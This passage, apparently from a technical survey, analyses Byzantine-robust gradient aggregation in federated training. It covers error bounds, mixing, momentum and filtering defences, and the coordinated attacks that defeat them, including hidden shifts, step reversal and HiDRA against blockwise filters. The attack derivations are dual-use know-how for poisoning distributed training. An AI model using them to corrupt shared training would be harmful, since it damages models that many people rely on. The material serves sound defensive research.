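*Fixing by Mixing* also proposes a step that improves many rules when few workers are corrupted. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients nearest to it, counting itself, and then passes the n averages to the rule. At least n − 2f of the gradients in each average are honest, so the averages of the honest workers lie closer together than their original gradients did. Unlike bucketing, mixing does this in every round. The new coefficient is at most

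8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

Mixing lowers the bound for the geometric median from 4.1 to 0.41 if 1% of the workers are corrupted. When more than about 9% are corrupted, the bound is higher with mixing than without. With four corrupted workers in 20, mixing raises it from 7.1 to 16.

Mixing performed much better in the experiments than this bound suggests. Seventeen workers, four of them corrupted, trained a network on handwritten digits that were divided very unevenly among the workers. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, using the model's best accuracy during training for each attack. Without corruption, plain averaging reached 98%.

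| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

The trimmed mean has the lowest possible κ of any rule, but without mixing it did far worse than the geometric median. Mixing nearly tripled the trimmed mean's accuracy. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that average-case rather than worst-case analysis might explain the gain. Another possible reason is that κ does not measure how errors grow with the number of parameters.

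### A small shift in every coordinate

A shift of δ in each of d coordinates is a shift of length δ√d. Suppose the honest gradients have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of a million coordinates, and a tenth of the workers are corrupted. The median of a single coordinate can then move by 0.14σ, and the whole vector by

0.14σ × √1,000,000 = 140σ

The corrupted workers can achieve this by all sending the same vector, slightly more than 0.14σ above the honest mean in every coordinate. The coordinate-wise median is then almost equal to that vector, even though nine in ten workers are honest.

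The average of N honest gradients has a typical error of 1,000σ/√N, or about 140σ when N is 50. A server with 10,000 workers, 1,000 of them corrupted, may therefore get a gradient no more accurate than the average of about 50 honest ones.

With the same noise and corrupted share, the geometric median can move by about 112σ, and a trimmed mean that discards a tenth from each end can move by about 210σ. Krum's error is about 1,000σ even when no worker is corrupted, because it returns a single worker's gradient. An attacker can move the plain average anywhere by sending long vectors, but it would move by only 14σ if the corrupted workers sent the vector used against the coordinate-wise median.

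The maximum error does not have to grow with the number of dimensions. The argument that no server can tell two shifted Gaussians apart still applies with a million parameters, but it concerns the distance between their centres along a single line. It therefore rules out guaranteeing a total error below 0.14σ, which is a thousandth of what the coordinate-wise median allows.

### Total variance and the spectral norm

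In the Gaussian example, κ gives no sign of this problem. The honest gradients have an average squared distance of dσ² from their mean, so the median's squared error divided by that quantity is

(0.14σ√d)² / (dσ²) = 0.02

for any d. The error has grown a thousandfold between one parameter and a million, but so has the yardstick. Measured against the length of one honest gradient's noise, 140σ looks small, yet all of it can point in a direction where the honest gradients vary by only σ.

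The spectral norm of the covariance is a sharper measure than the total variance. It is the variance of the honest gradients along the direction in which they vary most. The total variance is the sum of the variances along d perpendicular directions, so it is between 1 and d times the spectral norm. The two are equal when the gradients differ only along one line. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the spectral norm is σ² and the total variance is dσ².

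Gaucher and colleagues define a version of the robustness coefficient that divides by the spectral norm. They point out that the usual lower bounds come from examples with one parameter, where the two measures agree. Those examples therefore show that an error of f/(n − 2f) times the spectral norm is unavoidable, but they don't show that an error d times as large is. Filtering, which removes outliers along the direction of largest variance, achieves a coefficient of order f/(n − 2f) under the spectral-norm version.

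Suppose a coordinate-wise trimmed mean combines gradients from 16 honest workers and four corrupted ones. In each coordinate, a random four of the honest workers send 0, the other twelve send 1, and the corrupted workers send a huge positive value. The trimmed mean discards the four highest and four lowest values and returns 1, while the honest mean is 0.75. The squared error is a third of the variance in every coordinate, and so a third of the total variance. With many coordinates, the honest gradients vary about equally in the 15 directions that 16 points can span, so the squared error is about five times the spectral norm of their covariance.

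In a small system, the number of workers limits how much the choice between the spectral norm and the total variance can matter. Sixteen gradients vary around their mean in at most 15 directions, so the spectral norm of their covariance is at least a fifteenth of their total variance, even if the model has a billion parameters. The two measures can differ by a factor of d only when there are more honest workers than parameters. The gap is also smaller if the gradients vary mostly along a few directions.

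### Why the published rates differ

The literature describes the damage from corruption as proportional to ε, √ε or √(εd), and all three can be right under different assumptions. In the next table, σ² is the largest variance of the honest workers' gradients in any direction. The entries omit constants, logarithmic factors and sampling error.

| What the server can assume | Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | Best possible |
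|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, equal in all directions | εσ√d | εσ |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√(εd) | σ√ε |

With 1% of the workers corrupted and a million parameters, the first row gives 10σ and 0.01σ, and the second gives 100σ and 0.1σ.

Further down a column, ε becomes √ε because knowing only the variance isn't enough to distinguish corrupted gradients from rare honest ones. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues is linear in ε because they proved it for Gaussian noise, which is an easier problem.

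Coordinate-wise rules are worse than the best possible rule by a factor of √d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, explain why this factor is easy to miss in the result of Yin and colleagues (2018). The rate in that result includes a constant for the total size of the noise across all dimensions. For Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, this constant equals √d, so a rate written as ε/√b is actually ε√d/√b.

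Zhu and colleagues report that when only the variance in each direction is known, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median have errors of order σ√(εd) or more. The trimmed mean's error is of this order in the example above. The coordinate-wise median can have a larger error, close to σ√d in total even when no workers are corrupted, if the honest workers split into two nearly equal groups in every coordinate. Yin and colleagues avoid this case by assuming limited skewness.

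The row that applies depends largely on why the honest workers differ. The first row is a fair description if they draw examples from the same data, because each worker's average becomes more nearly Gaussian as b grows. If they hold different data, larger batches don't remove the differences, so only the second row is safe to use.

Sampling error narrows the gap between the columns. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can do better, up to a constant, than

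√(ε/b + d/(nb))

where the first term comes from corruption and the second from having only nb examples. With more parameters than workers, d/n is larger than 1 and the second term dominates, however good the rule is. The coordinate-wise error of √(εd/b) is then about √(εn) = √f times this floor. A perfect rule could thus reduce the error about twofold with four corrupted workers and tenfold with 100, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion.

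That comparison is for a single round. Over many rounds the sampling error largely cancels, but a steady push from corrupted workers does not.

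## Small coordinated perturbations that defeat the rules

Small perturbations can harm training if they consistently push in the same direction. Two attacks use vectors that can look much like honest gradients. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows how to hide a shift within the honest workers' noise. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows how to make the aggregate point the wrong way while it stays close to the true gradient.

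### Hiding in the scatter

Take honest gradients with mean μ and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The attack of Baruch and colleagues rests on four claims:

1. An honest gradient lies at a distance of about σ√d from μ.
2. A vector that differs from μ by zσ in every coordinate lies at a distance of zσ√d. If z is below 1, it is closer to μ than the honest gradients are.
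3. A rule that rejects distant vectors therefore keeps it.
4. If corrupted workers repeat the same shift in every round, the shifts add up, while the honest noise largely cancels.

With a million parameters, the honest gradients lie about 1,000σ from their mean, and this distance varies by only about 0.7σ between gradients. In a real network the noise is correlated across coordinates, so the distances vary more, but the average squared distance is still dσ².

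The server does not know μ, so it can only compare the gradients with one another. The squared distance from the shifted vector to each honest gradient is about (1 + z²)dσ², while the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2dσ². For z = 0.5 the first distance is 1.25dσ², so the corrupted vector is every honest gradient's nearest neighbour. Krum returns such a vector even if only one worker sends it. If several workers send identical copies, they can raise z somewhat above 1 and Krum will still return their vector, as in the earlier example of 20 workers in 100.

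Coordinate-wise rules don't measure distances. The attack works on them because many honest values lie even further out than the corrupted ones. Baruch and colleagues calculate how far out the corrupted workers can go and still control the median. With 24 of 50 workers corrupted, they need two honest workers beyond their own value to make a majority of 26. The formula in the 2019 preprint gives 1.75σ, the point exceeded by 2/50 of a Gaussian. But only 26 of the 50 workers are honest, so on average just one of them lies beyond 1.75σ. To have two of the 26 beyond their value on average, the corrupted workers can go only as far as 1.43σ.

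The shifts add up quickly. If the aggregate is off by 0.2σ in some coordinate in every round, the shifts total 20σ times the step size after 100 rounds, while the sampling error of an average over 41 honest workers has grown to only about 1.6σ times the step size. The parameter keeps drifting if the loss is flat in that direction, but if the loss curves upwards, the true gradient grows until it balances the shift.

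The corrupted vectors are hard to detect from distances or single coordinates, but they stand out along the direction of the shift. In that direction, honest gradients vary by σ, while the corrupted ones lie zσ√d from the honest mean. Filtering searches for such directions.

The attacker also needs to know μ and σ. In Baruch and colleagues' attack, the corrupted workers estimate them without seeing the honest workers' gradients. They hold data of the same kind, so they compute correct gradients and use the mean and standard deviation of these as estimates. With ten corrupted workers, the estimated mean is off by about 0.32σ in each coordinate, which is small enough for the attack to work.

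### The test with 51 workers

Baruch and colleagues divided the training data among 51 workers, which trained on their shares and sent back updated parameters instead of gradients. The arithmetic is the same, with σ as the spread of the workers' parameters. On CIFAR-10, their small network of about a million parameters reached 59.6% accuracy with no corrupted workers. They then corrupted 20% of the workers and shifted every coordinate by 1σ.

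| Rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Accuracy this implies | Calculated shift per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 1.0σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | about 0.8σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 0.5σ |
| Plain average | 28% | 43% | 0.2σ |

The reported falls must be relative to the original accuracy, since an accuracy of 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points. The last column is calculated for Gaussian noise with ten corrupted workers. Krum returns the corrupted vector unchanged. The average gives each worker a weight of 1/51, so ten corrupted workers shift it by about a fifth of what they send.

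The trimmed-mean variant in this test averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median. The corrupted values move the median by about 0.3σ. Of the 31 values nearest to it, ten are corrupted, and the average of the 21 honest ones is shifted in the same direction because they surround the shifted median. Bulyan first selects 31 of the 51 vectors. If all ten corrupted vectors are among them, the corrupted share rises from a fifth to about a third. Bulyan then averages only the 11 values nearest to the median in each coordinate, and about six of those are corrupted.

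In a separate test that supports this explanation, Baruch and colleagues shifted the parameters of all the workers, including the honest ones, and averaged them. Accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of 0.5σ and to 20.9% with 1σ. These figures are close to those for the trimmed mean (calculated shift 0.5σ) and Krum (1σ), so the size of the shift seems to account for most of the damage.

Averaging did best because it keeps every value, while the other rules discard honest values and so give more weight to the corrupted ones that remain. This result is a poor argument for averaging, because the attacker chose the vector to pass the other rules, and one long vector still defeats the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack, in which one corrupted worker sends a long vector and the rest send the small shift, so that the attack works whichever rule the server uses.

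The server can limit the damage from both small shifts and long vectors by using the geometric median. Baruch and colleagues did not test it, but we can calculate its shift from the balance of pulls. When d is large, a corrupted share ε of the workers can move it by at most ε/√(1 − 2ε) standard deviations in every coordinate. For a fifth of the workers, that is 0.26σ, only slightly more than the average's 0.2σ, and longer vectors don't increase it.

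The results depended strongly on the task. On MNIST, shifting all the workers by 1.5σ reduced accuracy only from 96.1% to 77.8%. Baruch and colleagues explain that workers agree more on an easier task, so there is less noise to hide the shift. With 12 of the 51 workers corrupted and a shift of 1.5σ, Krum again did worst and averaging best. On CIFAR-10, Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were corrupted.

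A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (NeurIPS 2019) asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail when their assumptions do not hold. The attack does not disprove the defences' theorems, but ordinary training rarely meets their conditions. With 51 workers, ten of them corrupted, Krum's original guarantee requires the true gradient to be about 20 times as long as one worker's noise. *A Little Is Enough* acknowledges in its published abstract that the attack requires the variance between the workers' gradients to be high enough.

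### Reversing the step

Baruch and colleagues' attack pushes every coordinate in a fixed direction regardless of the true gradient, while Xie and colleagues' attack pushes against the gradient. A small step lowers the loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, and a bound on the distance between the two does not guarantee that. If the true gradient has length 0.5 and the aggregate can be up to 1.0 away from it, the aggregate can point in the opposite direction. The risk grows as training approaches a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks.

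In their example for the median, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two corrupted workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which has the opposite sign from the honest mean even though it is only 0.2 away from it and within the range of the honest values.

The same thing happens whenever n = 2f + 1 and all the corrupted values lie below the honest ones, since the median is then the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues state that the attacker can reverse the expected step if the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1) in every coordinate. For 25 workers with 12 corrupted, this limit is 0.29σ. With Gaussian noise the attack can also succeed against larger gradients, because the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average 1.67σ below their mean.

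The theorem's conclusion is too strong for very skewed noise. Suppose each honest value is 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. The mean is then well below the theorem's limit, but no attack can make the median negative, because the median always lies within the range of the honest values. The attacker can still hold the median at 0, which stops progress but doesn't reverse the step.

With fewer corrupted workers, the attack works only on smaller gradients. If the noise is Gaussian, corrupting a fifth of the workers can shift the median by 0.32σ, enough to reverse any coordinate where the true gradient is smaller than 0.32σ in magnitude. If the gradient's entries are all about the same size, the whole step reverses once the norm of a worker's noise is about three times the norm of the gradient.

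Corrupted workers can defeat Krum by all sending the short vector −a·ḡ, where ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients and a is a small positive number. In Xie and colleagues' example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three corrupted workers send −0.1. The nearest neighbours of each corrupted value are the other two copies, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

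Their theorem for Krum covers the case n = 2f + 3. A corrupted vector then has f − 1 copies of itself and only two honest gradients among its neighbours. If every honest gradient lies within ‖ḡ‖ of the mean, those two are at most (2 + a)‖ḡ‖ away, so the corrupted score is at most 2(2 + a)²‖ḡ‖². Xie and colleagues also assume that no two honest gradients are closer than a‖ḡ‖. All n − f − 2 neighbours of an honest gradient are then at least a‖ḡ‖ away, and its score is at least (n − f − 2)a²‖ḡ‖². The corrupted vector wins if

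n − f > 2(2 + a)²/a² + 2

This requires more than 20 honest workers for a = 1 and more than 884 for a = 0.1.

The attack is easier than it appears from the theorem, which assumes that the honest gradients lie very close to their mean. With a million parameters and noise of length N, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2N². The squared distance from a corrupted vector to each of them is N² + (1 + a)²‖μ‖², where μ is the true gradient. If N is at least (1 + a)‖μ‖, the corrupted vector is no further from the honest gradients than they are from one another. If a second corrupted worker then sends the same vector, that vector gets the lowest score, however many honest workers there are.

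Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using 50 examples per round. They corrupted 12 workers in the attack on the median and 11 in the attack on Krum. The median failed for positive multiples a, and training stalled even when the corrupted workers sent zeros. Krum failed for small multiples, including a = 1, but rejected large ones. Both numbers of corrupted workers are close to the most that each rule can tolerate in theory, so these experiments are a harsher test than those of Baruch and colleagues.

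Averaging would again have done well against the gentlest version. If 12 of 25 workers send −0.1·ḡ, the average is 0.47·ḡ, which has the right direction and about half the length. If they send −10·ḡ, the average is −4.3·ḡ, which points in the opposite direction.

The same analysis suggests why earlier tests missed the problem. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, corrupted workers flipped their labels, which very likely put the corrupted values on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues did send the opposite of the true gradient, but they made it very long, and Krum rejects it at that length.

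### Attacks fitted to a known rule

Baruch and colleagues sent the same vector regardless of which rule the server used, but an attacker who knows the rule can search for the vectors that harm it most. The values 1.29 and 1.395, which moved Krum's output outside the honest range in the example with seven workers, are a small attack of this kind. They work against Krum in particular, and shift the median no further than two copies of 1.2 would.

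*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) formulates this search as an optimisation problem and applies it to four robust methods on four data sets. The resulting attacks substantially raised the error rates of the trained models. The paper also adapts two existing defences against data poisoning. One of them worked well in some cases, but in others neither was good enough.

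A more recent attack, *XFED* (2026), does without collusion between the corrupted workers. Krum was always open to this, because one well-placed vector is enough. A lone worker does have to estimate the honest mean, but it can do so by using more examples than it should. If it uses k times as many as an honest worker, the squared distance from its shifted vector to an honest gradient is

dσ²(1 + 1/k + z²)

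With k = 10, this stays below 2dσ², the squared distance between two honest gradients, for any z up to 0.95. Several workers have to push in the same direction to shift a median, but they may not need to communicate. For example, they could all push against the latest change in the model, which each worker can compute from the parameters it receives.

### Why a rule without memory can't recover

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a method cannot avoid all of the damage if it ignores which worker sent which gradient. The reason is visible in a model with one parameter θ and a loss of curvature h.

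As in a single round, the server cannot tell corrupted gradients from rare honest ones. Suppose that in every round most gradients equal hθ, but a share ε of them equal hθ + σ/√ε. If honest workers send these rare values, each worker now and then, the best θ is −σ√ε/h. If the same corrupted workers send them every time, the best θ is 0. A server that looks only at the collection of values in each round therefore ends up, in one of the two cases, at least σ√ε/(2h) from the optimum. On a quadratic loss, that costs at least

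εσ²/(8h)

The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues gives the same dependence on ε, σ and h, provided there are enough workers. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this error. The theorem applies to the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan, as long as the workers send plain gradients. A server that kept records could tell the two cases apart, because in one case the same workers send the rare values every time.

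### Worker momentum

Keeping records can be as simple as asking each worker for a running average. Worker i updates

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

in every round and sends mᵢ instead of its gradient gᵢ. If the true gradient hardly changes, the noise in each coordinate falls from σ to σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. A vector that is off by 1σ in every coordinate is then 14 times as far from the mean as an honest one, and Krum rejects it.

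The attacker can respond by reducing its shift to about 0.07σ. Momentum therefore reduces the damage per round 14-fold but doesn't eliminate it. Giving every honest worker a batch 200 times as large would have about the same effect, but would require computing more gradients.

The drawback is that the running average includes old gradients, computed at earlier parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues found the same trade-off in their proof, where a higher β brings the honest workers' momentums closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. They therefore choose β together with the step size. Longer runs use smaller steps, so old gradients stay relevant for longer and β can be closer to 1.

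With this choice, the remaining error goes to zero as training continues, if all honest workers draw from the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the average squared length of the true gradient over T rounds by a quantity of order

√((V/T)·(1/n + ε))

where V is the average squared length of one worker's noise. For 25 workers with a fifth of them corrupted, 1/n + ε is 0.24, compared with 0.04 when nobody is corrupted. The bound therefore asks for about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

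Experiments by both groups support the theory. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, corrupting five for Baruch and colleagues' attack and 11 for Xie and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved every rule they tested, and against the hidden shift, centred clipping with momentum performed very close to training without attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues compared training without momentum (β = 0) to training with β = 0.99 under four attacks, with five corrupted workers among 15 or 25. Without momentum, the hidden shift could do serious damage. At β = 0.99, all the rules covered by their theory reached about the accuracy of training without attackers.

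Momentum did not help every rule. Comparative gradient elimination, which the theory does not cover, did as badly on CIFAR-10 with momentum as without it. Centred clipping with momentum at β = 0.99 resisted the hidden shift, but it did much worse than without momentum when corrupted workers had flipped their labels.

An attacker can also exploit the defence's memory of earlier rounds. Centred clipping measures each vector from the previous aggregate, which any worker that knows the step size γ can compute as (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ)/γ from two successive parameter vectors. Clipping leaves a corrupted vector unchanged if it lies within the clipping radius of that point. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigns both of the 2019 attacks to get past centred clipping and introduces a new one, relocated orthogonal perturbation, that uses the momentum the server broadcasts. A share ε of corrupted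 workers still contributes at most ε times the clipping radius to each pass, but the centre moves with the aggregate. Their effect can therefore build up over several rounds, until the honest gradients pull the centre back as much as the corrupted vectors push it away.

### When the corrupted workers change

The theorems for momentum assume that the same workers are corrupted in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the corrupted group could change every round, their lower bound would apply to all methods, including those with memory. Xie and colleagues allow the group to change.

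Momentum can even make things worse in this case. Suppose a fault affects three machines in turn, one per round, and adds a vector v to the affected machine's gradient. In each coordinate, the median of the three raw gradients stays within the range of the two unaffected ones, however large v is. But each machine's running average includes v in a third of the rounds, so all three momentums end up off by about v/3. Their median is therefore also off by about v/3, and this error grows without limit as v grows.

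*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulates such a case with three workers over 3,000 rounds, in which the identity of the corrupted worker changes in 45, 90 or 999 of the rounds. The server combines the momentums with either the mean or the coordinate-wise median. Under this attack, the parameters drift towards worse points, and drift further as the attack grows stronger. Registering all participants, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggest, stops an attacker from reappearing under new names but does not address intermittent faults on registered machines.

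Running averages also help less when honest workers have different data. They remove the random part of each worker's gradient but leave the expected gradient on that worker's own data. If these expectations differ by 0.5σ in a typical coordinate, the spread stays at about 0.5σ even with β = 0.99, and corrupted workers can hide in it as before. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave this case to future work.

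### How many workers an attacker controls

The experiments described so far corrupted between 5% and 48% of the workers. Deployed federated systems have very large numbers of devices, so attackers may control a far smaller share of them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production federated learning, is the usual reference for this objection.

Some rules are much harder to attack when the share of corrupted workers is small. If one worker in a thousand is corrupted and the noise is Gaussian, an attacker can move the coordinate-wise median by only 0.00125σ in each coordinate. Over a million coordinates this adds up to a shift of length 1.25σ, while the sampling error of an average over 1,000 workers has length 32σ. The attacker would have to push in the same direction for several hundred rounds before the accumulated shift exceeded the accumulated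 noise. The shifts of the geometric median and the average of clipped gradients are also roughly proportional to the corrupted share ε, so a small share limits them in the same way.

Krum benefits much less from having more workers. A single worker that knows the honest mean can get Krum to select a gradient shifted by just below 1σ in every coordinate, whether there are ten workers or a thousand. The plain average is no safer than Krum.

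Servers in federated training often use only some of the devices in each round, so the corrupted share varies. If a server draws 50 devices at random from a population in which one in a thousand is corrupted, 95% of the rounds contain no corrupted device. Nearly all of the others contain exactly one, which is 2% of the devices in that round. With plain averaging, any round with a corrupted device could destroy the model. With a median or clipping, the attacker can give the model a small push about once every 20 rounds, and the honest gradients can undo it in the rounds between.

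The attacker's share of the workers also depends on how hard it is to join. An attacker who can register many fake devices is not limited to the devices it has compromised. Many systems also have few participants. If ten hospitals train a model together, one corrupted hospital is 10% of the workers, and it takes part in every round.

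## Filtering along the direction of largest variance

Filtering finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, where small coordinated shifts stand out. It works because if two sets of vectors share most of their members and neither varies much in any direction, their averages must be close.

### Why the bound contains no √d

Take any direction and look only at the gradients' components along it. Suppose the mean of a share ε of the gradients lies at a distance D from the mean of the rest. Removing that share moves the overall mean by εD. But the gap also adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance of the full set. If that variance is at most λ, removing the share can move the mean by at most

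√(λε/(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.1 and λ = σ², the bound is σ/3. If two sets share nine tenths of their members and both have variance at most σ² in every direction, applying the bound to each shows that their means differ by at most 0.67σ. The bound holds along the line joining the means, so it limits the whole distance between them, whereas coordinate-wise rules limit the shift only one coordinate at a time.

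The server can apply the bound directly, because the honest gradients make up a fraction 1 − ε of the gradients it receives. If the received gradients have variance at most λ in every direction, their plain average lies within √(λε/(1 − ε)) of the honest average, regardless of which workers are corrupted.

In the earlier example with a million parameters and very many workers, a tenth of the workers moved the coordinate-wise median by 140σ. Those workers also raised the variance along the direction of that shift from about σ² to about 1,760σ².

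### The filter, step by step

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives a filter for Gaussian data. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe a general version, which starts with equal weights on all the gradients:

1. Compute the weighted average m and the direction v along which the weighted gradients vary most.
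2. If the variance along v is below a threshold ξ, return m.
3. Otherwise, compute each gradient's squared distance τᵢ from m along v, and multiply its weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest of these.
4. Return to step 1 with the new weights.

Suppose eight honest workers send (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), two workers each, and two corrupted workers send (3, 3). The honest mean is (0, 0), but the average of all ten is (0.6, 0.6). The gradients vary most along the diagonal through (1, 1), with variance 3.68, whereas the honest gradients alone have variance 1 in every direction. Because 3.68 exceeds the filter's threshold, set here at 2, the filter reduces the corrupted workers' weights to zero, those of the two workers at (−1, −1) to 0.56, and the others only slightly. The new average is (0.12, 0.12), and the filter stops because the largest variance is now 1.10, below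 the threshold.

The honest workers at (−1, −1) lose weight because the corrupted ones have pulled the average away from them, but such losses are limited. Let σ² be the largest variance of the honest gradients in any direction. Suppose a tenth of the workers are corrupted and the variance along v is 9σ². The honest gradients' own spread accounts for at most 0.9σ² of this, and the distance between their mean and m accounts for at most another 0.9σ². The corrupted gradients therefore account for at least 7.2σ², so they lose at least four times as much weight as the honest ones in that pass. A similar calculation applies to later passes. Since the corrupted workers start with only a tenth of the total weight, the honest workers lose less than that before the filter stops.

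With ξ = 9σ², the final average is within 1.4σ of the honest mean, regardless of the number of parameters. The analysis in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) also covers an attacker who deletes some of the honest points.

The threshold ξ has to exceed σ², or the filter would keep discarding honest gradients. Choudhary and colleagues cite recommended values of √20·σ² (about 4.5σ²) and 9σ². If the honest data are known to be Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the threshold can be much tighter. The 2016 filter stops once the variance is within order ε·log(1/ε) of 1, which reduces the error from order √ε to nearly order ε.

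### The Tukey median

The Tukey median achieves a similar guarantee without a variance threshold. It scores each point by the smallest share of the gradients that any flat surface through the point leaves on one side, and selects the point with the highest score. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary median.

The worst cut is hard to find. The best known algorithms for the Tukey median take time exponential in d, according to Choudhary and colleagues, and the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist. Filtering avoids the search over cuts by using variance instead of counts. Variance depends on direction in a much simpler way, so standard linear algebra can find the direction that maximises it. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that any permitted weighting whose variance isn't large in any direction gives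 a good average. A general-purpose optimisation method can find such a weighting in polynomial time, but filtering is typically faster.

### The cost of the leading direction

The usual way to find the direction of largest variance is to compute the covariance matrix, which has d² entries for d parameters, and decompose it in about d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. At a million parameters, it would take nearly five years, and the filter might need to repeat it for every corrupted gradient.

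Implementations therefore cut each gradient into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates, filter each block separately and join the results. For a network with 1.7 million parameters, this gives about 1,700 blocks.

When there are few workers, the server can find the leading direction with less computation. The direction is always a linear combination of the n gradients' differences from their mean, so the server can find it from the n × n table of those differences' inner products. This takes about n²d operations, or 10¹⁰ for 100 workers and a million parameters, which is roughly as many as Krum needs. Later passes can reuse the table. A server with 100 workers could therefore probably filter whole gradients. Cutting them into blocks makes more sense when both n and d are large.

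But with few workers, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Suppose 80 honest workers send gradients with a million parameters and independent noise of variance σ² in each. By chance alone, the largest variance of these gradients along any direction is about 12,700σ², so the threshold must be higher. If it is √20 times this figure, 20 corrupted workers who stay just below it can shift the average by about 120σ. They can shift the coordinate-wise median by 320σ, so filtering improves on it by less than a factor of three. The average of the honest gradients alone has a sampling error of about 110σ.

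### Filtering in federated training

Zhu and colleagues built a federated training protocol around these estimators. In each round, the workers train on their own data and send the server the change in their parameters. The server can first average these changes within random groups of workers, as in bucketing. It then applies either a filter or a related method called No-Regret, which reduces the weights in smaller steps and limits the weight of any one gradient.

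Their theory assumes only that the gradients' covariance has bounded spectral norm. For strongly convex losses, filtering removes a factor of √d from the part of the error caused by corruption. However, the threshold for which they prove a breakdown point of one half leaves the sampling error √d times larger than necessary. Another threshold nearly removes this factor, and averaging the gradients within about 2εn random groups before filtering removes a further logarithmic factor. They don't prove a breakdown point of one half in either case. It remains open whether an efficient method can achieve the best error rate and the best breakdown point together.

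The experiments tested blockwise versions with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Filtering and No-Regret did well under all the attacks, while every competing rule failed against at least one. The versions that averaged groups first did worse than the plain ones, despite having better theoretical error rates. None of the attacks targeted the division into blocks.

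### HiDRA

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HiDRA to exploit that weakness. In each block, all the corrupted workers send the same vector. They shift it from the honest mean in the direction opposite to the honest gradients, as far as possible while keeping the largest variance in the block below the threshold. The filter stops at step 2 without reducing any weights, so the server returns the plain average of everything it received.

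With a threshold of √20 times the honest variance and ε = 0.2, the attack puts the corrupted vectors about 4.5σ from the honest mean and moves the average by 0.9σ. This is consistent with the guaranteed error bound of order √ε for one block, but the attacker can do the same in every block. Over c blocks, the average moves by 0.9σ√c, or about 37σ for 1,700 blocks. Since the number of blocks is proportional to d, the total error is of order √(εd), as for a coordinate-wise median. If the server filtered whole gradients instead, the corrupted ones would lie nearly 190σ from the honest mean along one combined direction.

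The experiments used blocks of 1,000 coordinates and 100 workers with similar data, and the measured shifts matched the predicted ones almost exactly. With a fifth of the workers corrupted, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10% in several settings where earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5%. On handwritten digits, accuracy with the blockwise filter dropped from 94% to 7%, and No-Regret did no better.

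The attack works even when the corrupted workers can't see the honest gradients. When they estimated the honest mean from their own data, accuracy still fell by 86 percentage points on digits and 65 on clothing. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, it fell by 26 points, compared with 62 when they knew the honest mean.

The shift is proportional to √ε, so it shrinks more slowly than the fraction of corrupted workers. At ε = 0.05, it is still nearly half as large as at ε = 0.2, and on clothing images the loss of accuracy was about the same for both. The server also used one threshold for all blocks, based on the largest variance in any block, which lets the attacker cause a larger shift in blocks where honest gradients vary little. Separate thresholds would remove this advantage, but each would still have to be a multiple of the honest variance in its block. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge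 that a defence built specifically against HiDRA could detect it.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

Choudhary and colleagues also argue that any rule whose bias has no factor of √d needs about as much computation as finding the direction of largest variance. In their example, the honest gradients are drawn from a standard Gaussian and have length close to √d. Half of the corrupted vectors lie along a random direction b₁ and half along a perpendicular direction b₂, also with lengths close to √d. The direction of largest variance is then close to b₁ − b₂.

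Suppose some fast rule returns a point near the honest mean. Subtracting this point from the plain average gives a vector between b₁ and b₂, so the corrupted vectors extend furthest along it. Scaling two perpendicular corrupted vectors to length 1 and subtracting one from the other gives b₁ − b₂. Apart from running the rule, these steps take time proportional to nd. A fast rule would therefore provide a fast way to find the leading direction for these inputs, and Choudhary and colleagues know of no such method.

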